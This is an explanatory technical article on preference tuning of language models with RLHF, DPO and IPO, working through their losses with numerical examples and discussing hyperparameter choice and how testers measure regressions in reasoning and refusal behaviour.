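# DPO, IPO and KTO: tuning language models on preferences, and testing for lost reasoning and safety

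## What preference tuning does and what it can damage

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training, usually a late one, in which developers adjust the model using judgments from people or other AI systems about which answers are better. Much of an assistant's recognisable manner, including its politeness, its formatting and its tendency to decline some requests, comes from this stage. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate model to score answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) don't need that scoring model. DPO and IPO learn from pairs of answers, and KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad.

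Preference tuning also affects answers other than the ones the judges compared. After tuning, a model can give replies that people like better but be worse at arithmetic or less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Tokens, responses and logs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a response, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the response has a probability of 0.01. The model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over responses, is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

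Products of this kind shrink fast. A response of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 10^−90, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Logarithms avoid this problem because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. The same response has a log-probability of about −208, which 32-bit arithmetic can easily represent.

Logs also make it easy to compare two models. Preference tuning usually keeps a frozen copy of the model from before tuning, called the reference model. The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. Because token probabilities multiply, raising the probability of each of 300 tokens by one per cent makes the whole response about 20 times as likely, which is a log-ratio of about 3.

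### From raw text to preference pairs

In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually comes next. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and scraps of calendar data. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later training stages, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

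The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), still trains the model to predict the next token, but the data are now prompts with good responses. The loss covers only the response tokens (Xiao and Zhu, 2025, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). SFT trains the model to imitate these responses but has no direct way to mark an answer as bad.

Xiao and Zhu give an example of the data used in preference tuning. A customer writes that an order is several days late and asks for an update. One response apologises, says it understands the disappointment and promises quick work on the problem. The other says, "Your package will get there when it gets there". An AI judge instructed to look for courtesy, clarity and real help prefers the apology. The prompt and its two responses form a preference pair, in which the apology is the chosen response, y_w (for "winning"), and the other is the rejected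 response, y_l (for "losing"). The apology doesn't tell the customer where the order is, which was the question, but it was chosen because it only had to be better than the other response.

Recipes differ in where they put preference tuning. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose 2022 recipe became the template for the field, ended with it. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, trains on about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, and finally uses reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, does its heavy reinforcement learning on reasoning problems earlier and adds general preferences at the end, mixed with more reasoning problems. The order matters when looking for damage because, in a recipe like R1's, preference tuning acts on a reasoning ability built in earlier stages. The reasoning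 problems in the mix presumably help to protect that ability.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a bare verdict, and training needs a formula that connects verdicts to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

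p(y_w preferred to y_l) = sigma(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where sigma(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the apology has a reward of 2 and the brush-off a reward of 1. The gap is 1, sigma(1) is about 0.73, and the model predicts that judges will pick the apology about 73 times in 100. A gap of 0 gives 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 gives about 95. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73, because the prediction depends only on the gap.

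The model allows for disagreement between labellers, which occurs in real data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, that the people who labelled their training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair of responses were equally close, that figure would fit labellers who each pick the better response with a probability of about 0.84, which corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 1.6. Most of the comparisons had a single labeller, so by this rough estimate about one label in six would go against the majority view.

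### RLHF and its costs

RLHF starts by fitting a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training lowers the loss −log sigma(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), which is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside the training group only about 70% of the time.

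The next step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, write the goal as

maximise: average reward − beta × KL(policy || reference model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average log-ratio over responses that the policy itself produces, and it is zero when the two models agree. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model produces them equally often. If the policy produces the better response 90% of the time, average reward rises by 0.4 and the KL divergence is 0.37. With beta at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.04, much less than the gain.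 With beta at 1, the penalty cancels nearly all of the gain, and reward minus penalty is highest when the policy produces the better response about 73% of the time.

Without the penalty, the policy would produce responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, where high scores are unreliable. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty also preserves variety, since a policy trained without it may settle on a few high-scoring answers.

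The machinery is heavy. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), works with four models, which Xiao and Zhu list:

- the policy, which is learning;
- the reference model, which supplies the penalty;
- the reward model, which supplies the scores;
- a value model, also learning, which estimates the reward still to come from an unfinished response.

Four full-size copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take 56 gigabytes for the weights alone, and the two models being trained need extra memory. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, single out the value model as a burden on both computation and memory. Developers can use smaller models alongside the policy, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion, but training still has to wait for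 the policy to generate new responses. Ouyang and colleagues' reinforcement learning run took about 12 times the computation of their SFT run.

That was still under 2% of the cost of pretraining GPT-3, the underlying model, so computing costs were hardly the main objection for a large laboratory. Rafailov and colleagues complained as much about complexity and instability. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it requires no sampling during training. Lambert dates its spread to late 2023, when several teams found that it needed a lower learning rate than they had been using. He also reports that reinforcement learning, despite its cost, still prevails in the strongest models.

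The source of the responses also matters. Responses are on-policy if they are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from other models or from people. According to Lambert, Tülu 3's preference pairs are on-policy, whereas a team that downloads a public dataset generally trains on other models' answers. If the dataset is fixed, even on-policy pairs become less representative of the model's current output as training changes the model. Xiao and Zhu therefore class DPO as offline learning and PPO, which samples new responses during training, as online.

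### What counts as damage

A regression is a measured loss, compared with the model before tuning, of something the model could do or reliably did. For example, a tuned model that solves 60% of a set of mathematics problems has regressed if it solved 66% before tuning under the same prompts and settings, but has improved if it solved 55%. Reasoning loss is a regression on problems that take several steps to solve. A safety regression is a fall in reliably safe behaviour, most often in the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests the model declines. A model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate, so testers also have to measure how often the model declines harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

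Seven public tests recur in the research on these losses.

| Test | What it contains |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics word problems that take several steps |
| MATH | Problems from school mathematics competitions |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | Mixed reasoning tasks, such as logical deduction and keeping track of objects |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on knowledge of 57 subjects |
| HumanEval | Python functions to write from a description, which a program then tests |
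| MBPP | Short, entry-level Python problems, tested in the same way |
| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests on many topics, scored by whether the model refuses or complies |

InstructGPT gave an early example of the pattern. After reinforcement learning it did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (two reading-comprehension tests), on HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, and the version they settled on overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still trailed on the other three. Labellers preferred that version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Nothing in the 85% would have alerted anyone to the lost reading comprehension. (The baseline is a loose one for present purposes: GPT-3 had been through neither SFT nor preference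 tuning, so the comparison does not show which stage did the harm.)

### What a preference judgment leaves out

The two results can differ because each judgment compares only two responses to one prompt, and the resulting loss contains only the probabilities of those two responses. But the update changes parameters that the model also uses for algebra, code and recognising dangerous requests. If the update makes the model worse at algebra, no term in the loss increases. Of the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model, 46% asked for a piece of writing and 11% for brainstorming, and the published breakdown has no category for mathematics. Labels on such prompts could not have shown a change in mathematical ability.

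The KL penalty holds the policy close to a model that still has the ability, but only on average over the training prompts. When those prompts are requests for stories, it restrains drift on algebra only indirectly. When Ouyang and colleagues raised beta, reward fell significantly and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Measuring the distance from GPT-3 instead of from the SFT model gave similar results. Mixing in pretraining text worked better, probably because it put something like the missing material back into training.

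Safety also depends on what the judges were asked. During training, Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers prioritise helpfulness to the user over harmlessness. The resulting model wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but much more toxic text when prompted to be toxic. Training had made it better at following instructions, and the preferences did little to train it to refuse harmful ones.

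A judgment on a mathematics problem does not necessarily test mathematics either. Xiao and Zhu print two solutions to a puzzle about the number of apps on a phone, which must be a multiple of 5 and less than 40. Both arrive at 35, but one reasons soundly, while the other allows 40 as a possible value and then subtracts 5 to fix the result. A judge who checks only the final answer can't tell which solution is better, and the faulty one may well become the chosen response if it is more pleasant to read.

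## Training on preference pairs with DPO

DPO and RLHF both aim to maximize average reward minus beta times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. For any given reward, there is an exact formula for the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to find the reward for which a given policy is optimal. Substituting that reward into the loss for training a reward model gives a loss for training the policy itself.

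### From the RLHF goal to the DPO loss

Let pi(y|x) stand for the probability of response y to prompt x under the policy, and pi_ref(y|x) for its probability under the reference model. For a reward r, the policy that maximises the RLHF goal is

pi_best(y|x) = pi_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward. It then divides by the partition function Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

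In the earlier example, two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model produces them equally often. With beta at 1, the products are 0.5 × e = 1.36 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so Z is 1.86 and the better response has a probability of 73%. With beta at 0.1, the factor for the better response is e^10, about 22,000, and the best policy produces that response almost every time.

To see why no other policy does better, substitute the formula into the goal. For a single prompt the goal becomes

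beta × log Z(x) − beta × KL(pi || pi_best)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at pi = pi_best.

For a real language model, nobody can compute this solution directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^1500 possible responses of 300 tokens, and Z(x) is a sum over all of them. Rafailov and colleagues instead took logarithms and solved for the reward:

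r(x, y) = beta × log(pi_best(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x)) + beta × log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and subtracting one reward from the other cancels the Z(x) term:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = beta × (log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l)

The difference in brackets is the margin. According to the Bradley-Terry model, judges therefore prefer y_w with probability sigma(beta × margin). The last step is to put the policy in training in place of the unknown best policy and look for the parameters that make the recorded judgments most probable. For each pair, this means lowering

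DPO loss = −log sigma(beta × margin)

This is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward, beta times the log-ratio, in place of the reward model's score. In principle, defining rewards this way doesn't limit which judgments they can predict or which policies can be best. Two rewards that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt predict the same judgments and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of rewards related in this way contains exactly one of the form beta × log-ratio, provided the reference model gives every response nonzero probability.

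DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, because the policy and the reference model together can score any response. It doesn't need a sampling loop either, because its loss is an average over pairs already in the dataset. The loss also needs no separate KL term because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the constraint enters through the reference model's probabilities. The drawback is that DPO never samples responses from the policy during training.

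### One pair, worked through

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected response −19. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693 for any beta. After some training, the policy's log-probabilities are −21 and −25.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −20 | −19 |
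| Log-probability, policy | −21 | −25 |
| Log-ratio | −1 | −6 |
| Implicit reward with beta = 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Probability compared with before | 0.37 times | 0.0025 times |

The margin is −1 − (−6) = 5. With beta at 0.1, the loss is −log sigma(0.5) = 0.474, a clear improvement. The rejected response was 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one before, and now the chosen one is about 55 times as likely.

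But the chosen response is only 0.37 times as likely as it was before training. The margin grew because the rejected response lost even more probability. A policy with log-probabilities of −19 and −23 would have the same margin, but its chosen response would be 2.7 times as likely as before training. Both policies have the same loss because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Drops in the probability of chosen responses are common. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for the DPO code in the open-source library TRL, explains that DPO typically widens the gap by making rejected responses less likely rather than chosen ones more likely.

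### The gradient and its weight

Training changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

−beta × sigma(−beta × margin) × (gradient of log pi(y_w|x) − gradient of log pi(y_l|x))

A step against this gradient pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Because both pushes act on the same parameters, the chosen response can still become less likely.

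The factor sigma(−beta × margin) is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected response is the better one. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, and the pair in the example has reached 0.38. With beta at 0.1, a pair with a margin of −30 has a weight of 0.95 and one with a margin of +30 has a weight of 0.05, so training concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order.

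Without the weight, training would maximise log pi(y_w|x) − log pi(y_l|x). This quantity has no upper limit, because the log-probability of the rejected response can keep falling indefinitely, and a pair the model has already separated would count as much as one it has not yet separated. Rafailov and colleagues tried this objective, known as unlikelihood training, and found that it could make the model degenerate. Asked to summarise Reddit posts, the model repeated the word "when" over and over. They left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was mostly meaningless.

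DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, which causes trouble when a preference is nearly certain. IPO addresses this problem.

### The procedure

1. **Obtain the SFT model and freeze a copy.** The frozen copy is the reference model, and the other copy becomes the policy. If the user names no reference model, Hugging Face's trainer uses the model as it was before DPO training.
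2. **Sample and label pairs.** The SFT model writes two or more responses to each prompt, and people or an AI judge pick the better one. Several responses per prompt yield more pairs: in one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews and made six pairs from every set of four.
3. **Compute four log-probabilities for each pair.** These are the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response under the policy and under the reference model. The reference values never change, so the trainer can compute them once in advance.
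4. **Update the policy.** The trainer works out the margin and the loss for each pair, averages the loss over a batch of pairs and takes one step. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat on further batches.
5. **Monitor the run.** Hugging Face's trainer logs the loss, the implicit rewards and log-probabilities of both responses, and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs whose chosen response has the higher implicit reward.

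The trainer also logs a margin, but it multiplies the log-ratios by beta first, so the margin in the worked example would appear as 0.5 instead of 5. In that example, the loss has fallen, the margin has risen and the pair counts as correct in the accuracy, even though the chosen response has become less likely. This drop shows up only in the chosen response's log-probability (from −20 to −21) and implicit reward (from 0 to −0.1), so someone who plots only loss and accuracy will miss it.

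### Beta and the learning rate

Beta determines how far the policy should move from the reference model for a given strength of preference. At the optimum, beta times the margin equals the reward gap. If judges prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1, so the best margin is 10 when beta is 0.1 and 100 when beta is 0.01. A lower beta therefore allows the policy to move further. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Thinking Machines' guide for users of its training service, describes higher values as more conservative.

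Descriptions of beta can seem contradictory, however. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) associates a larger beta with overly aggressive updates. The gradient supports both accounts because beta appears in it twice. Beta multiplies the whole expression, so a high value makes the first updates larger, but it is also inside the weight, which makes the updates fade sooner. At a margin of 5, the weight is 0.49 with beta at 0.01 but only 0.08 with beta at 0.5. Optimisers such as Adam and RMSprop rescale gradients by their recent size, which removes much of the first effect but leaves the second.

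The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Rafailov and colleagues used a default learning rate of 1e-6 (one millionth), a beta of 0.1 and batches of 64 pairs, but raised beta to 0.5 for summarisation. Thinking Machines advises starting with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate between 1e-6 and 1e-5, which is lower than for SFT. Hugging Face suggests a learning rate of about 1e-5 for adapters, which are small sets of new weights added to a frozen model.

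In a run of limited length, a small learning rate also keeps the policy near the reference model, whatever beta is, so it makes sense to search over the two together. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) tried up to four learning rates for each beta and kept the best. In its experiments with Llama models, DPO got steadily worse as the learning rate fell from 1e-6 to 5e-7, so a low learning rate can leave the model undertrained.

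The learning rate and beta can greatly affect DPO's results. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran DPO with a grid of learning rates and betas on five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting beat the worst by about 295 points of Elo, a rating scale from chess, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point. Each setting had a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance, but the 295-point gap probably isn't.

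DPO seems less sensitive to these two settings on narrower tasks. *An Empirical Study* trained a small model to recognise paraphrases, using the correct label as the chosen response and the incorrect label as the rejected one, and found that each setting had only a modest effect. The model had already been through nine rounds of SFT on the task, which left less room for DPO to improve it.

The best beta also varies from one setup to another. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with four values of beta. Test accuracy was highest at 0.1, where it reached 73.7%. It was 72.9% at 0.2, 71.8% at 0.05 and 70.1% at 0.01, where the model lost some of its ability to follow instructions. But Mahadik and colleagues found that 0.01 gave the best overall scores on their main dataset at all five model sizes. That was the lowest value they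 tested, so the best value may be lower still.

Good settings also transfer poorly between datasets and models. When Mahadik and colleagues switched to a different preference dataset, the best setting on the first dataset was the worst of nine for the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was also the worst for the 4-billion-parameter model. A short trial on the model itself was a much better guide. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that led after 30% of training was still the best at the end. The ranking after 30% was less reliable for the largest model, so Mahadik and colleagues recommend using early results to rule out weak settings rather than to choose the final one.

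Choosing the setting with the lowest loss on held-out pairs worked poorly. On a scale where 0 is the best available setting and 1 the worst, the settings chosen this way averaged 0.53 across the five model sizes. This is partly because the loss depends on beta even when the policy does not change. The log-probabilities in the worked example give a loss of 0.668 with beta at 0.01, 0.474 at 0.1 and 0.079 at 0.5. Mahadik and colleagues therefore also compared learning rates at a fixed beta, but the agreement between loss and test scores still ranged from clearly positive to clearly negative. They suggest choosing settings by several tests of chat quality while checking separate tests of knowledge and reasoning for regressions. The best setting can differ between the two kinds of test. For the 4-billion-parameter model, chat quality was best at a learning rate of 4e-7, while the average of the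 other tests was best at 2e-6.

### When the pairs came from another model

The derivation assumes that the pairs are sampled from the reference model. If the pairs are off-policy, as in most public datasets, the reference model may assign both responses in a pair a tiny probability. In that case, training mostly changes the probabilities of responses that the policy would almost never write, and affects its output only indirectly.

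Rafailov and colleagues' remedy is to run SFT on the chosen responses first and use the result as both the reference model and the starting policy. Thinking Machines likewise recommends a light SFT phase, or collecting fresh preferences on the model's own responses. SFT is less work, but it is probably not worth doing if the model already writes better responses than the chosen ones. Fresh pairs are more work because someone has to generate and label them, but they match what the model writes. A small mismatch may not matter much, since DPO worked well on Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation pairs, which came from a different SFT model with similar training.

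### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

In the first task, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier both labelled the pairs and served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. Across 22 training runs, DPO obtained the highest reward at every level of divergence, outperforming even a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores directly.

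The second task was to summarise Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%. At higher temperatures, PPO's results fell sharply, while DPO's held up better. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The researchers then tested the same models on news articles, which were not in the preference training data. DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

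For dialogue, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations. In GPT-4's evaluation, DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's chosen responses. It did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. The researchers used that sampling method as a rough stand-in for PPO because they could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the untuned Pythia, so the evidence that DPO outperforms PPO is weaker for dialogue.

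GPT-4 was a reasonable judge by the standards of the time. It agreed with people on the DPO summaries 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time. But its preference did not always indicate a better response. In one published dialogue example, a user asks for help with an essay on the civil rights movement. The DPO model writes that the movement lasted from the 1950s to the 1980s and contributed to the rise of "the Black Power and Civil Rights Movements", and continues until it reaches the length limit. GPT-4 preferred this to a short reply asking what the essay was about, on the grounds that it was more detailed. The experiments didn't test mathematics or the refusal of harmful requests, so they could not have shown the regressions that concern developers now.

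### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

The derivation makes DPO and RLHF two routes to the same policy, but only under certain conditions. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, set them out. The judgments must follow the Bradley-Terry model, there must be unlimited data, and training must find the exact optimum. The reward model must also be able to represent the true reward, and the policy network must be able to represent the best policy. They then ask what happens when a network is too limited for its task:

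| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Same optimum | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

If only the reward model is too limited, RLHF passes that model's errors on to the policy, while DPO avoids them by fitting the policy directly. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF still learns the right reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO has to fit the judgments with the limited network, so it may produce a worse policy. If both are too limited, the two methods still perform equally well when the networks have matching limits.

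With limited data, DPO can be less accurate than a reward model even when both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the reward depends on only k of a response's d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reduce its error to about k × log(d)/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these are 1,000/n and roughly 70/n, ignoring constants. The case is artificial, and ordinary reward-model training doesn't restrict the number of features this way, so the result proves that a gap is possible but doesn't show how large it is in practice.

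The two methods must also use the same beta. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that they then share an optimum even if the judges disagree, although it may not be the policy that serves the judges best on average. Suppose 60% of judges value response A over B by 5 points, and 40% value B over A by 50. A wins about 60% of the comparisons, so both methods favour it, even though B is worth 17 points more on average.

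Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for the further condition that the best RLHF policy must make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. This can fail if the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. In the worked example, the reference log-probabilities differ by 1 and beta is 0.1, so a reward gap above 0.1 reverses the order. If the log-probabilities differed by 50, as they easily could when the chosen response is much longer, the reward gap would have to exceed 5, so judges would have to prefer the chosen response more than 99% of the time.

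Yang and colleagues' conclusion that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives in such cases seems too strong, because the algebra of the derivation holds whichever response the best policy favours, and they acknowledge that RLHF also ends up favouring the rejected response here. But their result does show that a falling DPO loss does not guarantee that the policy favours the chosen response. If the policy in the worked example had log-probabilities of −20 and −19.5 for the chosen and rejected responses, the loss would have dropped to 0.668 with the rejected response still more likely. A large initial gap is hard to close because the weight shrinks as training narrows it, and is below 0.01 by the time training has made up a difference of 50 in log-probability.

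Unlimited data is the condition that most obviously fails in practice. To learn that judges prefer a response 73% of the time, training needs many verdicts on that pair or on similar ones. Most datasets contain only one verdict per pair, which on its own looks like a 100% preference. The loss for such a pair keeps falling however large the margin becomes.

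## Limiting the preference gap with IPO

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) trains on the same pairs as DPO, but its loss is lowest at a finite margin. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* after showing that DPO's KL constraint weakens as preferences approach certainty.

### When one response always wins

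Suppose every judge prefers response A to response B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted preference reaches 100% only if the reward gap is infinite. DPO's best margin is the reward gap divided by beta, so it is also infinite, whatever the value of beta. The best policy never produces B, even if the reference model produces it half the time. The constraint is already weak when the preference is strong but not unanimous. With beta at 0.1, the best margin is 22 for a preference of 90%, 46 for 99% and 69 for 99.9%.

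Small samples make preferences look certain when they aren't. If judges prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favour A 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and the dataset will then show a 100% preference for A. Most datasets have only one verdict per pair, so every preference looks certain, even though one verdict in five would favour B in this example. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO's exact optimum on such data doesn't depend on the reference model.

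Real training runs stop well short of that optimum. Hu and colleagues say that early stopping, weight decay and the limits of the network are among the factors that keep a DPO policy near its reference model. They also accept that DPO often works well.

In theory, an RLHF reward model trained on unanimous verdicts should also learn infinite gaps, but developers regularise it and in practice it underfits, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can still balance them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by dropping the reward model.

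### From log-odds to win rates

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from a general objective:

maximise: average of Psi(p(y preferred to y')) − tau × KL(policy || reference model)

Here y is sampled from the policy, y' is sampled from whatever produced the dataset's responses, and Psi is any non-decreasing function. The parameter tau has the same role as beta in the RLHF objective.

One choice of Psi is the log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring y to y' equal the reward gap r(y) − r(y'). Averaging over y' leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the objective has the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. The log-odds have no upper limit and rise steeply near certainty, so moving from a 99% preference to 99.6% adds about as much as moving from 50% to 73%.

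IPO uses the identity function instead, Psi(q) = q. The first term is then the policy's win rate, the chance that a judge prefers its response to one from the dataset's source. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the gain that the KL penalty must balance is always finite. The objective also doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, and it still makes sense if judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The best policy has the same form as before, with each response's win rate in place of its reward:

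pi_best(y|x) is proportional to pi_ref(y|x) × exp(win rate of y / tau)

Suppose the dataset's source and the reference model both produce responses A and B equally often, and A always beats B. A is compared with itself half the time, which counts as a 50% chance of winning, and with B the other half, so A's win rate is 75% and B's is 25%. IPO's optimal policy produces A with probability sigma(0.5 / tau), which is 0.51 when tau is 10, 0.62 when it is 1 and 0.993 when it is 0.1. DPO's optimal policy produces A with probability 1 at every setting.

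### The loss for recorded pairs

As in DPO, comparing two responses to the same prompt removes the partition function. What remains is a condition that the best policy satisfies for every pair:

margin of y over y' = (win rate of y − win rate of y') / tau

Training could minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, but nobody knows the win rates. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that a single verdict, 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses, can replace the difference in win rates. Averaged over the data, this changes the training loss only by a constant. The proof requires the two responses to be independent samples from the same source.

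Each recorded pair then supplies two terms. With the chosen response first, the verdict is 1 and the target is 1/tau. With the rejected response first, the verdict is 0 and the target is 0. Averaging the two gives

½ (margin − 1/tau)² + ½ margin² = (margin − 1/(2 tau))² + constant

and dropping the constant leaves

IPO loss = (margin − 1/(2 tau))²

The loss uses the same four log-probabilities as DPO, so the rest of the training procedure can stay the same.

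A 2025 paper uses the acronym IPO for a different method, so a reported "IPO" result may not come from this squared loss. Many papers write beta for tau, but in Chen, He and colleagues (2026), *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, beta is the inverse of tau, so a higher beta means a weaker constraint.

### Where training stops

With tau at 0.1, the target margin is 5. The policy in the DPO worked example, with log-ratios of −1 and −6, has this margin, so its IPO loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training. DPO would keep increasing the margin. The table shows how a training step affects the margin from several starting values, with beta and tau both at 0.1. Positive numbers mean the step raises the margin, and negative numbers mean it lowers it.

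| Margin | DPO loss | DPO push | IPO loss | IPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | +0.050 | 25 | +10 |
| 5 | 0.474 | +0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.313 | +0.027 | 25 | −10 |
| 20 | 0.127 | +0.012 | 225 | −30 |

The sizes of the pushes aren't comparable between the methods because the losses have different scales. The important difference is their sign. At a margin of 10, IPO pulls the policy back towards the reference model, while DPO never does this for a pair with a consistent label.

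Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive how the margin of a single pair changes during training. Under DPO the margin grows with the logarithm of training time, so with beta at 0.1 each doubling of training time eventually adds about 7 to it. Under IPO the distance between the margin and its target shrinks exponentially. They report the same contrast in five model families, but they fit a calibration parameter to connect the theory to full training runs. The experiments therefore support the shapes of the curves, unbounded under DPO and bounded under IPO, better than they support any exact value.

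Their formulas for mislabelled data also apply when verdicts conflict. The next table gives the margin at which training settles when a pair, or a group of very similar pairs, has many verdicts.

| Share of verdicts for the better response | DPO, beta = 0.1 | IPO, tau = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

Removing the only wrong label in a hundred barely changes IPO's final margin but raises DPO's from 46 to infinity. IPO's result therefore depends much less on whether a small sample happens to be unanimous.

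A low tau can still produce an extreme policy. In a small simulation with tau at 0.00001, which sets a target gap of 50,000, Hu and colleagues found that IPO put nearly all the probability on one response, as DPO did.

### The bandit experiments

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses from a fixed set of responses. Here there were three responses and no prompt. The policy had one adjustable score per response, and the scores were converted to probabilities. They trained it for 18,000 steps with batches of nine comparisons and repeated each experiment ten times.

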